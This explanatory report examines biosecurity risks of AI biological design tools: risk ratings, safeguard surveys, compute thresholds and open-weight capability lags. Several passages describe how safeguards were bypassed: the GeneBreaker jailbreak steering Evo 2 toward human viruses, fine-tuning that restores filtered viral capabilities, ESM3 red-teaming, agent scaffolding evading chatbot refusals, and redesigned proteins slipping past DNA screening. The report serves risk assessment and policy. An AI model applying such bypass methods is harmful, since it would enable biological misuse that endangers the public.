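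Suitable data may be a bigger obstacle than compute. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's questions and training documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and these are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Producing the dangerous material would require rarer expertise, though nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

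## How many biological design tools are judged hazardous, and how many have safeguards?

In 2025, researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological design tools and rated 13 as high concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open source. In a newer and much larger survey, Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 1.4% of specialised biological models. The two studies cover different sets of models, so they don't show how many hazardous tools lack safeguards. Neither tested what the tools can do.

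### What the tools do

A biological design tool is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Many of the tools work with proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. The shape largely determines what a protein does. Four of the main classes are:

| Class | What it does | A beneficial use |
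|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | Predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence | Finding places where a drug could attach |
| Protein design | Proposes a sequence for a protein with a desired shape or function | Making proteins that bind to a disease target |
| Genome models | Predict the effects of mutations and generate DNA sequences | Designing enzymes that insert a gene at a chosen site |
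| Viral-vector design | Alters harmless viruses that carry genes into cells | Delivering gene therapy to the right tissue |

Biological design tools include Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, which designs proteins; and the Arc Institute's Evo 2, a genome model. Others design small molecules, model the immune system or predict the properties of pathogens. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how scientists used protein models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would also want to predict which variants escape immunity.

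Biological design tools help a beginner much less than a chatbot does. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, explain that an ESM3 user supplies what is known about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, returning a string of amino acids or a set of three-dimensional coordinates. The user has to know which protein is worth designing, judge whether the output is plausible, and then make and test the molecule.

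Refusals are also harder to build into biological design tools than into chatbots. A chatbot can decline a request whose wording reveals a harmful purpose, but a partial protein sequence usually doesn't show why the user wants it completed.

### The Global Risk Index

The assessment of the 57 tools is called the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe. The researchers defined eight classes of tool and found examples through a literature search, expert suggestions and targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, then chose 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse.

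Zakaria reports that 1,131 tools were found, while Chan and colleagues report 1,107. The presentation may use an updated count. Both report that 57 tools were assessed in detail, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the ratings.

The researchers gave each of the 57 tools one score for capabilities relevant to misuse and another for maturity and availability, then combined the two into an overall score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* labels the highest group Red and the middle group Amber.

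| Rating | Recommended response | Tools | Share of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Action | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Case-by-case follow-up | 15 | 26% |
| Remainder | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* bases its claim that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high misuse potential on the figure in the table. It adds that 61.5% of these, or 8 of 13, are fully open source. Reclassifying one tool would change the second percentage by about eight points.

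The 61.5% figure does not show that dangerous tools are especially likely to be open, because availability is part of the overall score. An open tool is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable tool that its developer keeps private. Chan and colleagues report that the Index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, so developers apparently did not restrict the more hazardous tools any more than the others. They also report that 47 of the 57 tools (82.5%) had at least one open-source component.

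The 23% also doesn't apply to all the roughly 1,100 tools, because the researchers deliberately assessed leading ones. If none of the others deserved a Red rating, the share would be about 1%. The true share is probably higher than that but well below 23%, since most of the remaining tools didn't make the shortlist.

RAND's summary doesn't rank the eight classes. The only hazardous function it names among the Red tools is predicting mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Pathogen prediction is therefore clearly a concern, but the summary doesn't show whether it ranked above protein or viral-vector design.

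### How reliable the ratings are

The Index is a structured expert judgement based mainly on what developers have published, and nobody tried to build anything with the tools. Zakaria presents it as a way to choose which tools to study further, and recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful results) for the priority ones. A Red rating is therefore a reason to test a tool, but much weaker evidence of danger than a test that produced harmful results.

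Ratings of this kind can be too high if a tool that performs well in its developer's paper does badly on a different protein or virus, and too low if a tool has a hazardous ability that its developer never looked for. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not disclose which 57 tools it assessed, so readers have to take the ratings largely on trust. Withholding the names is reasonable, since a public list of the most hazardous open tools would help people who want to cause harm.

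The share of leading tools rated as high concern also depends heavily on the dividing line between Red and Amber. The two groups together contain 28 tools, so a stricter panel that rated every Amber tool Red would put that share at 49% instead of 23%.

Qureshi and colleagues' analysis of ESM3 shows how much such assessments depend on judgement. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and concluded that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and express them in broad terms such as "realistic possibility", so another group could easily reach a different number.

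RAND has also developed a method for scoring the risk of modifying a biological agent. According to Marshall and colleagues, it rates both the actor's capacity and the modification itself, using risk factors such as whether the change would alter the range of hosts, help the agent evade immunity or make it spread more easily. The method can therefore give different scores to a novice and a well-equipped laboratory attempting the same modification, whereas a single rating for a tool can't reflect how differently the two would benefit from it. But it still relies on assessors to judge how likely each actor is to succeed.

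Researchers have little experimental evidence for checking any of these scores. The National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of AI-enabled biological tools. A later forum post, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, argues that researchers still lack basic measurements of what these models can do, although they now have several tests for general-purpose AI.

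Ratings also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will search for new tools automatically and flag some for expert review. It will include a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools, though RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate.

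### How many have safeguards

Epoch AI has surveyed safeguards twice. Its first survey, reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), covered data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals during use and access controls. Fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had any of these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the result as 3% of 375, or about 11 models.

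This definition was generous because a developer that evaluated its model, found a danger and released the model unchanged would still have counted as having a safeguard. Villalobos and Atanasov note that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards, so the risk is probably smaller than the 3% figure suggests.

The newer survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024, including frontier language models such as GPT-5.2 as well as specialised tools. It also records risk assessments and evaluations separately from safeguards, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 3%. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Epoch AI reports.

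| | Frontier language models | Other biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the survey | 22 | 1,174 |
| Documented safeguards | 21 | 17 |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 18 | 12 |
| Test of a risk-relevant ability before release | 19 | 9 |

The survey found safeguards on 3.2% of all models. Nearly all the frontier language models had them, compared with 1.4% of the others. Only 0.8% of the others were tested for dangerous capabilities. Evo 2 is one of the few specialised models whose developers reported such work.

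Epoch AI probably missed some safeguards. It used language models to extract information from papers, then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. This check removes false reports, but it doesn't find safeguards that the language models missed or that developers described only on a website. Even if the true share of specialised models with safeguards were five times what Epoch AI found, it would be only about 7%.

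Many of these models may not need safeguards, which is a better reason not to be alarmed by the 1.4%. Protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of the database, and much of this work is ordinary drug research. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, largely sets aside tools used for benign classification, interpretation or quality control. The most useful figure would be the share of Red tools with safeguards, but neither the Index's published results nor Epoch AI's survey provides it.

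The safeguards vary in strength, and Epoch AI did not judge whether they work. Of the 17 specialised models that had any, 11 had safety techniques applied after the main training and six were trained on filtered data. For example, the training data for Evo 2 and the open-weight version of ESM3 excluded certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Only one of the 17 had filters on requests or outputs during use, the most common safeguard among frontier language models.

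Chan and colleagues report that researchers have partly undone Evo 2's data filtering by training the model on the kinds of viruses its developers had left out.

Restricting access can be a stronger safeguard, but only if the developer keeps control of the model. Google DeepMind limits its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions of ESM3 only through a service with safety filtering. In Epoch AI's newer survey, 3.8% of the models are available only through such a service, while 58% have public code for running them and 23% have public weights.

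Specialised tools have so few safeguards partly because universities produce the vast majority of them, whereas large companies make most frontier language models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that self-regulation is less likely to succeed among many research groups in different countries than among a handful of technology companies. A university group that publishes its code so that others can reproduce its results may have no biosecurity specialist and no service through which to control access. In August 2026, RAND nevertheless recommended nine measures, including protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

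### Does laboratory skill still stand in the way?

The main argument for worrying less about these tools is that a digital design can't infect anyone until someone physically makes it. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, finds that specialised biological tools are harder to use than chatbots but produce more impactful results. It expects most users to lack the hands-on knowledge, materials and equipment to make anything physical from those results. Qureshi and colleagues cite a similar argument by Peppin and colleagues, who think current tools are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world biological risk.

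Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool can increase the risk without removing every obstacle. Suppose an attack has seven independent steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 60% on four of the steps, the chance of completing all seven roughly doubles, to 0.6^4 × 0.5^3, or 1.6%.

But if one of the other three steps is laboratory work at which a novice succeeds 1% of the time, the tool still doubles the attacker's chances, but only from 0.016% to 0.032%. The same tool adds far more absolute risk when used by people who already have laboratory skills. The objection is therefore strong for novices and fairly weak for trained biologists, who are also best able to use these tools without help.

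Laboratory evidence mostly supports the objection so far. Language models brought no significant benefit in the trial of 153 novices, but the trial didn't test specialised design tools. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which anyone used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. However, according to a later analysis they cite, trials like the one with novices understate the risk because people exaggerate the importance of hands-on knowledge.

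A newer reply is that language-model agents can now operate the specialised tools. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicts that people will send biology questions to agents, which will run a set of these tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Users would then not need to know which tool to choose or how to read output such as a list of coordinates.

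Chan and colleagues report that Claude has already autonomously designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs. An agent called CRISPR-GPT planned gene-editing experiments that junior researchers carried out successfully. On ABC-Bench, language models designed pieces of DNA and programmed a laboratory robot. Researchers have also begun to measure directly how well language models use protein design tools, with a benchmark called ABLE.

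Agents can also weaken safeguards. Chan and colleagues cite a study, BioVeil MATRIX, in which the software around a model made it possible to get help that would be restricted if someone asked the model directly. An agent that breaks a project into small technical steps may never produce a request that looks harmful. The high safeguard rate among frontier language models is therefore only partly reassuring about what people could do by combining those models with an unprotected biological tool.

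The evidence is much stronger for work at a computer than for work in a laboratory. In a 2026 study that Chan and colleagues describe, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The users in the CRISPR-GPT experiment were junior researchers, so it doesn't show that an agent can replace laboratory training.

Automation may eventually reduce the need for that training too. BioMARS, which combines language-model agents with a two-armed robot, grew and maintained cells about as well as people did by hand, according to Chan and colleagues. But someone who wanted to use it for harm would need the robot, a laboratory and the biological materials. Suppliers who check DNA orders can still stop some people from getting those materials. However, Zakaria notes that Microsoft researchers found AI-generated sequences that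 these checks missed, which led to work on better detection.

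## Does training compute indicate which biological design tools are hazardous?

Training compute is a poor guide to which biological design tools are hazardous. From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States had a threshold of 10^23 FLOP specifically for such tools. The largest biological models used several times that much compute, but researchers have designed working viral genomes with the help of a model that is probably below the threshold. Removing a small part of a model's training data can weaken a hazardous ability while barely changing the compute used to train the model. The evidence comes from only a few models, mostly the Evo family of genome models and the ESM family of protein models.

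### The 10^23 threshold

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", a thousandth of its general threshold of 10^26. According to the order's text on GovInfo, this threshold applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting.

Companies with models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the models' weights and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, including whether the models made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons.

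Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* points out a gap in the biological rule, which covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Galactica-120B, a language model, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its training data included protein and gene databases. It probably fell outside the rule because most of that data was text.

The same gap could have exempted a much larger model. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences, and that a typical 10^25 FLOP model is trained on around 10 trillion tokens. If sequences average 200 amino acids and each amino acid is one token, the sequences total 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of that training data. A developer could have included all of them without having to report the model under either threshold.

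### Which models exceed it

Evo 2, the Arc Institute's genome model, is the largest biological model whose compute is easy to estimate. The preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* gives 40 billion parameters for the larger version and 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA for the dataset. The model reads one base pair per token, so the usual formula gives

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

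This is 22 times the biological threshold, but only 22% of the European threshold of 10^25 and 2.2% of the Californian and New York thresholds of 10^26. The formula is less exact for Evo 2's unusual architecture, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than four to move the model across any of these thresholds.

The table compares Evo 2 with two other models. The figure for xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the biotechnology company BioMap, comes from Epoch AI. The figure for Evo 1 is calculated with the same formula from the 7 billion parameters and 300 billion nucleotides that *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports.

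| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 | 0.13% | 0.013% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 | 6% | 0.6% |
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 | 22% | 2.2% |

When Epoch AI compiled its mid-2025 list of very large models, it looked for biological models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. Its newer biology database, which includes ESM3, has compute estimates for only a small subset of models, and those estimates range from 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP. ESM3 is therefore very probably below the European threshold too.

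Biological models are approaching the general thresholds more slowly than they once seemed to be. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that their training compute had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. If compute had kept growing eightfold a year from xTrimoPGLM, which finished training in June 2023, the largest run would have reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the time the Evo 2 preprint appeared 20 months later. That is nine times what Evo 2 used. Villalobos and Atanasov also find that the fast growth ended around 2021.

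Training compute also varies by type of model. Epoch AI reports that the leading protein language models, which generate sequences, use about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised models, such as AlphaFold. A single compute threshold for both types would mostly cover the language models, whether or not they were more dangerous.

### What removing viral data did

*The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that excluding viruses that infect humans from Evo 2's training data made the model worse at modelling the genomes of these viruses and at making predictions about them. When researchers prompted Evo 2 to generate such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. EvolutionaryScale removed viral proteins from the training data for the open version of ESM3, which also noticeably reduced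 that model's performance.

Removing viral sequences from a model's training data barely changes its training compute. Only 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from viruses, so removing them all would cut training compute by roughly 2%, assuming the sequences are of average length. The filtered and unfiltered models would fall on the same side of almost any compute threshold, although the filtered model would contain much less information about viruses.

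### How much of the ability further training restores

Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it on the missing data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) measures how much capability this restores in the 7-billion-parameter version. Its test suite, BioRiskEval, covers modelling the genomes of human viruses, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting how deadly a strain is.

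For the first ability, the researchers trained the model on some viruses and tested it on related ones they had held back. When they held back a single species, the model needed only 50 training steps to predict that species' genome about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. When they held back a whole genus, a broader group, the model improved much less: its error measure fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps in one case and didn't fall significantly after 2,000 in the other. Data filtering is therefore a weak obstacle for someone who has data on close relatives of a virus and a stronger one for someone who doesn't.

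Wei and colleagues compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 0 means the ranking is useless, and 1 means it is perfect.

| Model | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, as released | Model's own scores | 0.034 |
| Evo 2, after further training | Model's own scores | 0.164 |
| Evo 2, as released | Probe | 0.159 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Probe | About 0.10 |

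A probe is a simple statistical model that makes predictions from the values inside a network. Wei and colleagues fitted one to 5,600 measured mutations and tested it on about 148,500 others. The released version of Evo 2 did about as well with the probe as the retrained version did without it, so filtering had not removed everything relevant.

The further training took 28.9 hours on one H100 chip, or about 5 × 10^19 FLOP at 50% utilisation, which is a two-thousandth of the old biological threshold. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a vast number of harmless projects.

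However, the recovered ability is weak. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and conclude that the model's abilities are "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". Llama 3.1-8B, a language model not trained on DNA data, reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's correlation, so part of the result may reflect something simpler than biological knowledge. Chan and colleagues warn that models can solve some sequence benchmarks using superficial features such as a sequence's length or composition.

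Evo 2 predicted how deadly virus strains were in mice better than Llama did, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with about 0.26. But the researchers fitted this probe to only 37 examples and used a single type of virus. They also reported the best result from any layer of the network, which tends to inflate both figures.

Chan and colleagues describe a separate study in which researchers trained Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people. The model became modestly able to identify variants that escape immunity. Modest results may still matter if they reduce the number of candidates someone has to test, but neither study measured that.

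ESM3's data filtering also has limits. Chan and colleagues cite red-teaming in which ESM3 rebuilt known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts. *SafeProtein* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of test, hides part of a protein, has the model fill it in, and compares the sequence and predicted shape with the original. When a tenth of the protein is hidden, the result must match at least 95% of the original sequence. If that percentage covers the whole protein, a model needs to get only about half of the hidden part right. Completing a known protein is also much easier than designing a new one.

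Developers could also make open-weight models harder to retrain. Chan and colleagues describe a way to "lock" a genome model's weights so that ordinary further training restores less of a restricted ability. Attackers who knew about the method still recovered some of that ability.

### GeneBreaker

An attacker may be able to misuse a model without retraining it. *Systematic Biosafety Evaluation of DNA Language Models under Jailbreak Attacks* describes GeneBreaker, an automated system that searches for prompts and steers a model's output towards known human viruses. It worked on Evo models for all six virus categories tested, and its highest success rate on the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 was 60%.

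Plain prompts had produced only random DNA, so the result depends heavily on elicitation. A developer who tries a few obvious prompts could wrongly conclude that filtering has worked.

GeneBreaker counted an attempt as successful if software rated Evo 2's output similar enough to a known virus, so its success rate doesn't measure how often the model designs a working virus. The genomes of many known viruses are already public, so a model that reproduces one adds little risk. A model that could make useful changes to a genome would add more, but that ability is harder to judge without laboratory work.

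### Working bacteriophage genomes

The best laboratory evidence of genome design involves bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, not people. According to *AI Generates Viral Genomes*, researchers further trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Evo 1 and Evo 2 on about 14,500 genomes from one family of phages. They then generated new genomes, selected the most promising and had them made. Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the phages were viable and had substantially new sequences.

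Neither model took much compute to train. Evo 1 used about an eighth of the 10^23 FLOP threshold. If the smaller Evo 2 trained once on the full dataset, it used at most 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of 10^25. The specialised data, human selection and laboratory testing also contributed to the result.

The study is weaker evidence about viruses that infect people, because the researchers started from a small, well-understood phage and had thousands of related genomes to train on. Chan and colleagues cite later work suggesting that Evo 2 can produce viable phages only within a narrow range around known sequences. The study also didn't test Evo 2's filtering, since the Arc Institute had not excluded phages.

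### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

DNA suppliers screen orders for sequences similar to known hazards. Protein design tools can weaken this screening because proteins with quite different sequences can have the same shape and function. In a 2025 *Science* study, Wittmann and colleagues used such tools to redesign proteins of concern and found that existing screening did not reliably detect the new versions.

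The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly, and Chan and colleagues report that revised screening methods substantially improved detection. Wittmann and colleagues also evaluated four screening systems and found that some updated ones could detect proteins of concern, but warned that advances in protein design would soon require stronger tools. Missing a redesigned protein is a screening failure even if the protein wouldn't work, so these results don't show how many designs were dangerous.

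A compute threshold would miss many tools of this type. In Epoch AI's newer database, most biological models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as many as Evo 2's dataset contains.

Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on how much compute the design tool used. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for federally funded institutions to buy DNA only from suppliers with robust screening and customer checks, according to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The plan also calls for enforcement, instead of relying on institutions to declare that they comply.

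### Whether larger models are more hazardous

Within a family of models, more compute seems to increase capability. The GeneBreaker study concludes that scaling up DNA models increases their potential for misuse. Epoch AI reports that protein language models have benefited greatly from scale, and that xTrimoPGLM beats the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmarks, though these benchmarks measure general performance, not hazard.

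Compute is much less informative across model families, because a language model can use a lot of it without learning much about DNA. Llama 3.1-8B took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, judging by Epoch AI's figure for the smallest Llama 3 model. That is nearly twice the most that the smaller Evo 2 could have used in one pass through its data, yet Llama did worse at predicting both mutations and virulence.

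A small specialised tool can also match a larger, more general one. Wei and colleagues tested a 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, a protein model, which was less than a tenth the size of the Evo 2 model they tested. ESM-2's developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data. It ranked mutations about as well as a version of Evo 2 that had been trained further, and far better than Evo 2 as released. ESM-2 was very probably below the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, because reaching it would have required training on about 26 trillion tokens, or some 18 passes through all known protein sequences by the estimate above.

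The comparison is not entirely fair to Evo 2, because the laboratory data concerned changes to proteins. ESM-2 models proteins directly, but the researchers had to translate each protein into DNA for Evo 2. This difference is also a reason to doubt that one compute threshold can suit both types of model, since the better tool for a task may be the one that models the kind of molecule the task involves.

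None of these results shows a size beyond which more compute stops helping. Epoch AI thinks that the availability and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse-related abilities. Consistent with this view, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs attributed large improvements in its drug-design system to proprietary data and methods.

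### Compute, training data or function

The main argument for using compute, apart from its early availability, is that large models often become the basis for others. In Epoch AI's newer database, 253 models, about a fifth of the total, are further-trained versions of an existing model, so a rule aimed at a few large base models could affect many later ones. But the most common base is the ESM-2 family, with 58 derived models, and a 10^23 threshold would very probably have missed at least one model in that family. GovAI similarly argues that policies designed for chatbots, such as reporting rules for high-compute models, may do little about the risks from biological tools.

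Training data is a better indicator than compute. Results for Evo 2 and ESM-2 suggest that training on viral data affects how well a model makes predictions about viruses, and a developer knows what is in a dataset before training starts. Of the 1,009 models in Epoch AI's database with information on training data, 38 used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Checking those 38 first would be far more efficient than checking all 1,009.

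Training data also has drawbacks as an indicator. Scientists need viral sequences to develop vaccines and track outbreaks, so most models trained on them are probably meant for beneficial work. Outsiders can't inspect private datasets, which NTI expects to become more important. Someone can also train a model on hazardous data after its release, as the experiments with Evo 2 showed.

A tool's function, meaning what it can predict or design and how well, is the best indicator of hazard because it is most directly related to the harm. Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected, within hours, from avoiding toxic molecules to finding them. The model then listed tens of thousands of candidates, although its original training compute had not changed. Chan and colleagues' risk scheme accordingly rates protein design as moderate risk by itself and higher when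 the user can also have DNA made, though they call the scheme a heuristic and have not validated it.

Judging tools by their function requires someone to measure it, and few developers of specialised tools do. Testing every model would be impractical, so training data is best used to choose which models to test. If a model's weights are public, the tests should include further training, because Evo 2's scores suggested almost no capability on viral mutations until Wei and colleagues retrained it.

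## How often do models below the thresholds match frontier models?

Epoch AI has general capability scores and compute estimates for 19 open-weight models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and released between January 2025 and January 2026. None matched the best model available at the time of its release, seven matched the best model from six months earlier, and all 19 matched the best from a year earlier. Comparisons of dangerous capabilities are much scarcer, and their results are less consistent.

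### Three meanings of "match"

Epoch AI and CAISI publish how many months leading models lag behind the frontier, not how often models catch up. An analyst who wants to calculate a frequency from their data has to choose a standard for what counts as catching up.

Under the strictest standard for matching frontier models, a model must equal the best model available when it is released. This standard is close to the EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, so it is useful for testing whether the Act's compute threshold misses models that legislators wanted to cover.

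An analyst could instead ask whether a model matches the best models from six to twelve months earlier. This comparison matters more for safety if those older models already needed safeguards, which several developers thought possible in 2025.

The most lenient standard counts a model below the threshold as a match if it equals at least one model above the threshold, even a weak one that is old or inefficient.

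### One scale for models and tests

Testers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, so raw scores are hard to compare. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, gets around this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. A question that strong students usually fail must be hard, and a student who answers hard questions must be strong. In the simplest version, the chance of success is

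P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and a model needs results on at least four to get a score. Benchmarks can differ in difficulty and in how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. At launch, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

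The ECI measures general capability, not danger. A specialised model can score low on it despite being very capable in its own field, which makes the index less useful for assessing hacking or biology capabilities.

### Counting the matches

Epoch AI's table from May 2026 lists 12 open-weight models that were released from July 2025 to January 2026, have an ECI score, and were trained with an estimated compute below 10^25 FLOP. Their scores range from 138.9 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 148.2 for Kimi K2.5. Six beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), only Kimi K2.5 beat Grok 4 (147.4), and none reached GPT-5 (150.0).

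All 12 models beat the 137.7 scored by GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. GPT-4.5's estimated training compute is 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American thresholds as well as the European one.

The numbers of matches for the rest of the table are below. The frontier on a given date is the highest-scoring model, open or closed, available on that date.

| Release period | Models | Best of the same date | Best of six months earlier | Best of a year earlier | Some earlier model above 10^25 |
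|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| January to June 2025 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

The table also has 27 eligible models from 2023, and none of them scored as high as GPT-4.

The rise in the last column is misleading because the 2024 group includes many small models, while every model in the later groups took at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Eight of the 2024 models used that much, and all eight matched some model above the threshold. But only three of the eight matched the best model of a year earlier, so the change in which models Epoch AI scored does not fully explain the improvement on that standard.

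An earlier analysis, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, also supports the one-year figure. It found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

The zeros apply only to open-weight models. OpenAI's closed model o1-mini, which Epoch AI thinks was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, scored 136.7 in September 2024. That was the highest score of any model available, slightly above the 136.0 of o1-preview, which was released the same day. In April 2025, o4-mini scored within half a point of o3. If Epoch AI is right about these models' training compute, small closed models have reached the frontier or come very close to it.

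The answer also depends on which threshold is used. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each had the highest score on the index at release, and their estimated compute is between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Models below the Californian and New York thresholds have therefore led the index, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

Several strong open-weight models are missing from the count. DeepSeek V4-Pro has no ECI score, and GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 have no compute estimate in the table. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026, above GPT-5. If it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, then a model below the European threshold passed GPT-5 about eight months after GPT-5's release.

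Even the 19 recent models are not a representative sample of models below the threshold, because Epoch AI prioritizes evaluating frontier models and covers smaller ones less completely. The 100% rates therefore describe prominent models from large developers, not the thousands of others that people can download.

### How uncertain the counts are

Many of the matches depend on tiny differences in score. In the latest period, Kimi K2.5 and the experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2 each beat the best model of six months earlier by 0.1 points. The third match, by Qwen3-235B's reasoning version, had a margin of three points. A slight change in the scores could reduce the number of matches in that period from three out of 12 to one.

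The uncertainty in each score is far larger than 0.1 points. Kimi K2.5's interval runs from 145.1 to 154.6 and GPT-5's from 146.4 to 157.6. Of the 12 models, 11 have intervals that overlap GPT-5's, so counting any overlap as a match would give 11 matches with GPT-5 instead of none. But all 12 intervals also overlap Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so an analyst who required intervals that don't overlap could not say that any of the 12 had beaten it.

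Overlap between two models' intervals is a poor test of whether their scores differ, because some of the error affects many models together. For example, if one benchmark is misleading, removing it may raise or lower several scores at once. Epoch AI therefore resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates every score each time, and compares the two models within each resample. This can reveal a consistent difference between models even when their intervals overlap.

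Scores also change as new results come in. Kimi K2 had 134.8 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 140.6 in the May 2026 table. That 5.8-point increase is larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4.

### Why one lag is four months and the other eight

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better, meaning that the open-weight model beat that leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

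That rule is generous, since a model can lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as level. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, which implies a similar lag of roughly seven months.

The lag applies to open-weight models regardless of their training compute. Until early April, though, the leading open-weight model in the table always had estimated training compute below 10^25 FLOP. That model was first DeepSeek V3.2 and then Kimi K2.5.

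CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind. It applied the simple formula above to individual tasks, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. On its scale, 200 points triple the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A gap of 400 points therefore multiplies the odds by about nine. (Ratings in chess, which use the same kind of scale, make it exactly ten.)

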